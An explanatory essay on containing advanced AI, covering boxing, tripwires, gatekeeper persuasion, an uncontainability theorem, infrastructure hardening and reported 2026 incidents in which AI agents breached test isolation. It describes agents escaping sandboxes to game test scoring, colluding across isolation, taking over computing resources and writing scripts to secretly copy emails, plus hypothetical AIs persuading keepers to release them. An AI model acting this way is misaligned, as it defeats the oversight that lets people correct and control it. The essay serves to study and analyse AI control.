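Guarding the one building that holds an AI is far easier than guarding a whole society against an AI that has escaped. The building has a few doors, a known set of cables and a known staff. After an escape, a government might have to search millions of computers for the AI, and by then switching systems off may be too late.

Isolation also gives developers time to study the system. They can test it for months and delete it if they dislike what they find. If the AI were already on the internet, they might not learn it was dangerous until it did something they couldn't undo.

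The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls containment "boxing" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a summary of the book for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, John Danaher divides an AI into sensors, a processor and actuators (the parts through which it acts). Boxing restricts what goes into the sensors and what comes out of the actuators. In physical containment, the machine sits in a sealed room without robot arms or similar equipment. The room would need metal shielding, because a computer might produce radio signals just by moving electrons in its circuits. Danaher suggests that this risk is easy to overlook. There may be other gaps that nobody has thought of, and a box that looks secure could make its owners careless.

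In informational containment, developers limit the data that passes in and out of the AI. In the most extreme version, the AI receives typed questions and can reply only "yes" or "no".

Bostrom would combine boxing with tripwires, which shut the project down if the AI crosses a set limit. For example, detectors could pick up an attempt to send a radio signal, and regular tests could catch a sudden jump in ability. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the book, adds "honey pots", which tempt a dangerous AI into revealing that it is dangerous. All of these work best on a system that can't yet recognise a test. Developers might also loosen the tripwires if they tire of alarms interrupting their work.

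The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET, thought proposals to keep AI in a simulated world were unnecessary, since the easiest answer was to unplug the machines running it. This is more plausible for a confined AI than for one that has already spread, but the people confining it would still have to realise in time that they need to unplug it.

Biologists have long worked to contain dangerous pathogens, and their record is good but not perfect. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a photographer at Birmingham's medical school caught the disease and died. The virus almost certainly came from a laboratory in the same building, even though it could not plan an escape and nobody wanted to let it out.

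### Every answer is a way out

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal he called the "leakproof" singularity. The singularity is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers imagined it happening inside a simulated world, where researchers could watch the AI but it could not affect the real world. He argued that a leakproof version is impossible, or at least pointless. What the researchers see can change what they do, so watching the AI lets it affect the real world, and if they never watched it, they would have no reason to run it.

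Chalmers also wanted to stop information from getting in, because an AI that had read human writing could work out what would persuade its keepers. But developers today train their models on a large part of everything people have written, so a contained model like today's would start out knowing a great deal about people. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its simulated world almost certainly would. He still recommended simulated worlds as a safer place to start with earlier, weaker systems.

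The people who operate the box may be its weakest part. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI in text conversations with volunteers, who tried not to let him out. He won the first two games. In three later games, with money at stake, he won once and lost twice. Five games is a small sample, the players knew that nothing real would escape, and Yudkowsky never published the transcripts. Still, even a human was able to persuade people who had expected to refuse.

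Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, reply that persuasion is uncertain even for a superintelligence, and that it risks detection. They suggest requiring several people to act together before anything can happen. Suppose that five people must all agree to open the box, and that the AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each one:

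0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

If an AI must persuade five gatekeepers to release it and has a 1 in 10 chance with each, its chance of persuading all five is 1 in 100,000, assuming their decisions are independent. The first person it approached would refuse nine times in ten and could raise the alarm. But if the AI had a 1 percent chance of finding one story that convinced everybody, such as an epidemic that only it could stop, its overall chance would be at least a thousand times higher. Extra gatekeepers help most when they have different information and work for different employers.

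### A sealed medical adviser

Suppose a group of hospitals builds a superintelligent system that is allowed to answer only medical questions. It runs in a shielded room with no network connection. Doctors type in questions and read the answers on a screen.

Even yes-or-no answers could let the AI do a lot of damage, because each one doubles the number of outcomes it can choose between. After 20 questions, it can steer the doctors towards any of about a million outcomes. A full treatment plan gives it far more choice. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10 to the power of 1,500 ways to fill a 500-word page, although most of them are nonsense.

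How people use an answer probably matters more than how long it is. The doctors might ask which of 2,000 approved drugs is most likely to slow a rare disease. They already know each drug's side effects, and they can run a trial before relying on the suggestion. A bad answer would waste money and some patients' time. The doctors could instead ask for an entirely new drug. Chemists would then make the molecule for reasons they might not understand, and patients would take it. A trial could show that the drug worked but miss a harm that appeared ten years later.

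The AI might gain more access without harming or deceiving anyone. It could give excellent answers for a year and then truthfully say that it would save more patients if it could see new trial results as they came in. If the hospitals refused, they would have to explain why to families. Chalmers expected this kind of pressure, since an AI could point to all the diseases it would cure if people let it out. A competing hospital that had already connected its AI would add to the pressure.

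Limiting the AI to a narrow subject would help less than it seems to. Medical literature covers psychiatry, addiction and the mistakes tired doctors make, and an AI trying to influence its keepers could use all of these. Bostrom makes the same point about a system that knows only the chemistry of peptides, the short chains that make up proteins. A superintelligence might infer far more from such data than the people who chose it expected.

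The hospitals could limit the system to questions whose answers they can check, such as a diagnosis that a biopsy could confirm. That would still be very useful. But people want a superintelligence mainly for answers they could not have found on their own, and those are often the hardest to check.

### Why no perfect checker can exist

The gatekeepers' job would be easier if a program could reliably tell them whether an AI's plans would hurt anyone. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can write a program that always gets this right. The proof relies on a much older result, that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever finish.

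Some programs eventually stop, and others run for ever. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will stop. If a checker could do this, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The program would run for ever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run for ever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

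A perfect harm checker would take a program and its input, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. It would always finish, and would answer "harmful" exactly when running the program would hurt people. A second program would then block whatever the checker called harmful and allow everything else. The proof that no such checker exists goes as follows:

1. Take any program, T, about which someone wants to know whether it stops.
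2. Write a new program that first runs T and then carries out an action that is certain to harm people.
3. While T is running, nobody gets hurt, because T is only a calculation and has no contact with the outside world. The new program therefore does harm if T stops, and never reaches the harmful action if T runs for ever.
4. Ask the harm checker about the new program. "Harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
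5. The harm checker has now solved the halting problem for T. Since T could be any program, this contradicts Turing's result, so the checker cannot exist.

For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop only if it found one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To judge whether the combined program was safe, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

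Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and that at least one harmful action is available to it. Under these assumptions, no single algorithm could determine in every case whether the superintelligence would cause harm. Rice's theorem, a related result, implies that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it is superintelligent, so people might not know when they needed the box.

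### What the theorem leaves possible

The paper proves less than its title suggests. Under its definition, a machine is containable only if people can block it when they have reason to predict harm and let it act when they don't. A guard who blocked every program would stop all the harmful ones but fail this test, because he would also stop the harmless ones.

People could therefore build a cautious checker. It might spend an hour on each program, allow those it had proved harmless and refuse all the others. It would refuse many safe programs, some of them useful, but the theorem does not rule out such a checker. The paper accepts that approximate checking is possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero, and a cautious checker would aim to make those errors refusals of safe programs.

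The theorem doesn't rule out physical isolation either. A computer that can send nothing out of a sealed room can't act on the world, whatever it is calculating, so nobody has to predict its calculations. The proof depends on this, since its third step assumes that a calculation with no outside contact harms nobody.

The theorem also does not rule out people judging particular programs. The paper compares this problem to finding "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No algorithm can identify them at every size. When the paper came out, about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online group made up largely of amateurs settled all of them, proving that the longest-running five-state machine that ever stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. The six-state case is vastly harder, so this result does not guarantee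 that people could do the same for something as complicated as an AI.

Engineers can already prove that some software is correct, such as programs that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that these methods work only on very restricted programs, while a superintelligence would have to take in the whole state of the world to help with problems such as epidemics. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that engineers could verify the small program that passes messages in and out of the box.

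The paper assumes that somebody has already written a precise definition of harm, but writing one may be the harder problem in practice. A checker for the medical adviser would have to predict a new drug's effects on people over decades, and nobody could program that even for a computer that was certain to stop.

### AI agents that got out in 2026

In 2026 AI systems reached outside computers several times while companies were testing or training them.

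| When | What the company meant to isolate | What the AI reached | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test | Hugging Face's production systems | paused part of its training for two weeks and added an AI monitor |
| from April; disclosed 30 July | Anthropic models taking cybersecurity tests | systems at three outside organisations | stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
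| September | an OpenAI agent in training, with limited internet access | another organisation's chatbot | paused training of its most capable models and later cut off their internet access |

Isolation is supposed to give developers time to study an AI, but that time is of little use if they aren't monitoring it. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier.

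The agents do not seem to have wanted freedom. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its August 2026 investigation that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored. An AI with no wish to escape can therefore still break out of a box to get something useful for its task. METR also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

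Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He has warned about such systems for years, and told the story to argue that developers don't know how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves.

Anthropic's failures were due more to human error. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company had set up the tests incorrectly. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

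The September training incident at OpenAI was smaller, and the company stopped the affected run, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

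These incidents are better evidence about how carefully leading companies isolate AI in practice than about air gaps, because the agents were working in connected data centres, behind restrictions that the companies had got wrong or that didn't hold. Testing early helped the companies find these flaws while their systems were still weak enough to stop, but they found several only after outsiders' computers had been affected.

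Even a perfect box would not restrain AIs built outside it. *Superintelligence 13* points out that boxing mainly stalls for time, and that somebody less careful could meanwhile build an AI with no restrictions. A political scientist commenting on the guide objected that people who discuss these methods tend to write "we", as if every government and laboratory would take the same precautions. *Superintelligence 13* allows that a contained AI might be useful enough to help people reach a safer position first. They would then rely on its advice and face the same difficulties as the hospitals.

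### Hardening what the AI could attack

People could also leave the AI where it is and harden the things it might attack, by changing power stations, water systems and networks so that an outside attacker can't do serious damage through them. Unlike a box, hardening would protect people from an AI that someone else had built carelessly, and from a person who used an obedient AI as a weapon.

It would also be worth doing even if no superintelligence ever arrived, since criminals and hostile states attack the same systems. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls measures that are useful either way "no regret" investments.

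Vermeer and Heitzenrater think the best defences would rest on limits no amount of intelligence can overcome. In their main example, Alice wants to send Bob a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their secret keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger encryption. Finally they use a one-time pad, a list of random numbers shared in advance and used only once. If Alice wants to send the digit 7 and the next number on the list is 5, she adds them and sends the last digit of the total, 2. However clever AIvan is, he learns nothing from the 2, because every digit from 0 to 9 could have produced it and all are equally likely. He could still steal the list or trick Bob into reading the message aloud.

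Simple machinery can have the same advantage. A water company could install a chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, even if an attacker took over its software. The attacker could still switch the pump off and leave the water untreated. Power companies can keep hand-operated switches, like the ones Ukrainian workers used in 2015. They can also send readings out of a plant over a link that physically cannot carry commands back in.

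Vermeer and Heitzenrater present all this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They claim only that such defences would slow an attacker down and make it easier to detect, not that the defences would be perfect.

Hardening has to protect an enormous number of systems. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them run by a handful of people. If hardening worked at 99.9 percent of them, an attacker could still get into 50. That would be a disaster for 50 towns, but the rest of the country could send them water. Hardening can fail in some places and still save most people, whereas containment might fail after a single escape.

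It would also take a long time. Utilities often keep control equipment for 15 years or more, and many would be slow to replace it early to guard against a threat they had never seen. RAND's researchers say the tools people would need in a crisis have to exist long before it starts. If AI went from harmless to superintelligent within a year or two, most of the old equipment would still be in use.

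Even a well-defended society would be vulnerable to some attacks. Secure power stations would not protect people from a new pathogen, or from an AI that slowly covered the land with its own factories and energy sources. They would not prevent a gradual handover of control either, because the owners would have given the AI the controls themselves.
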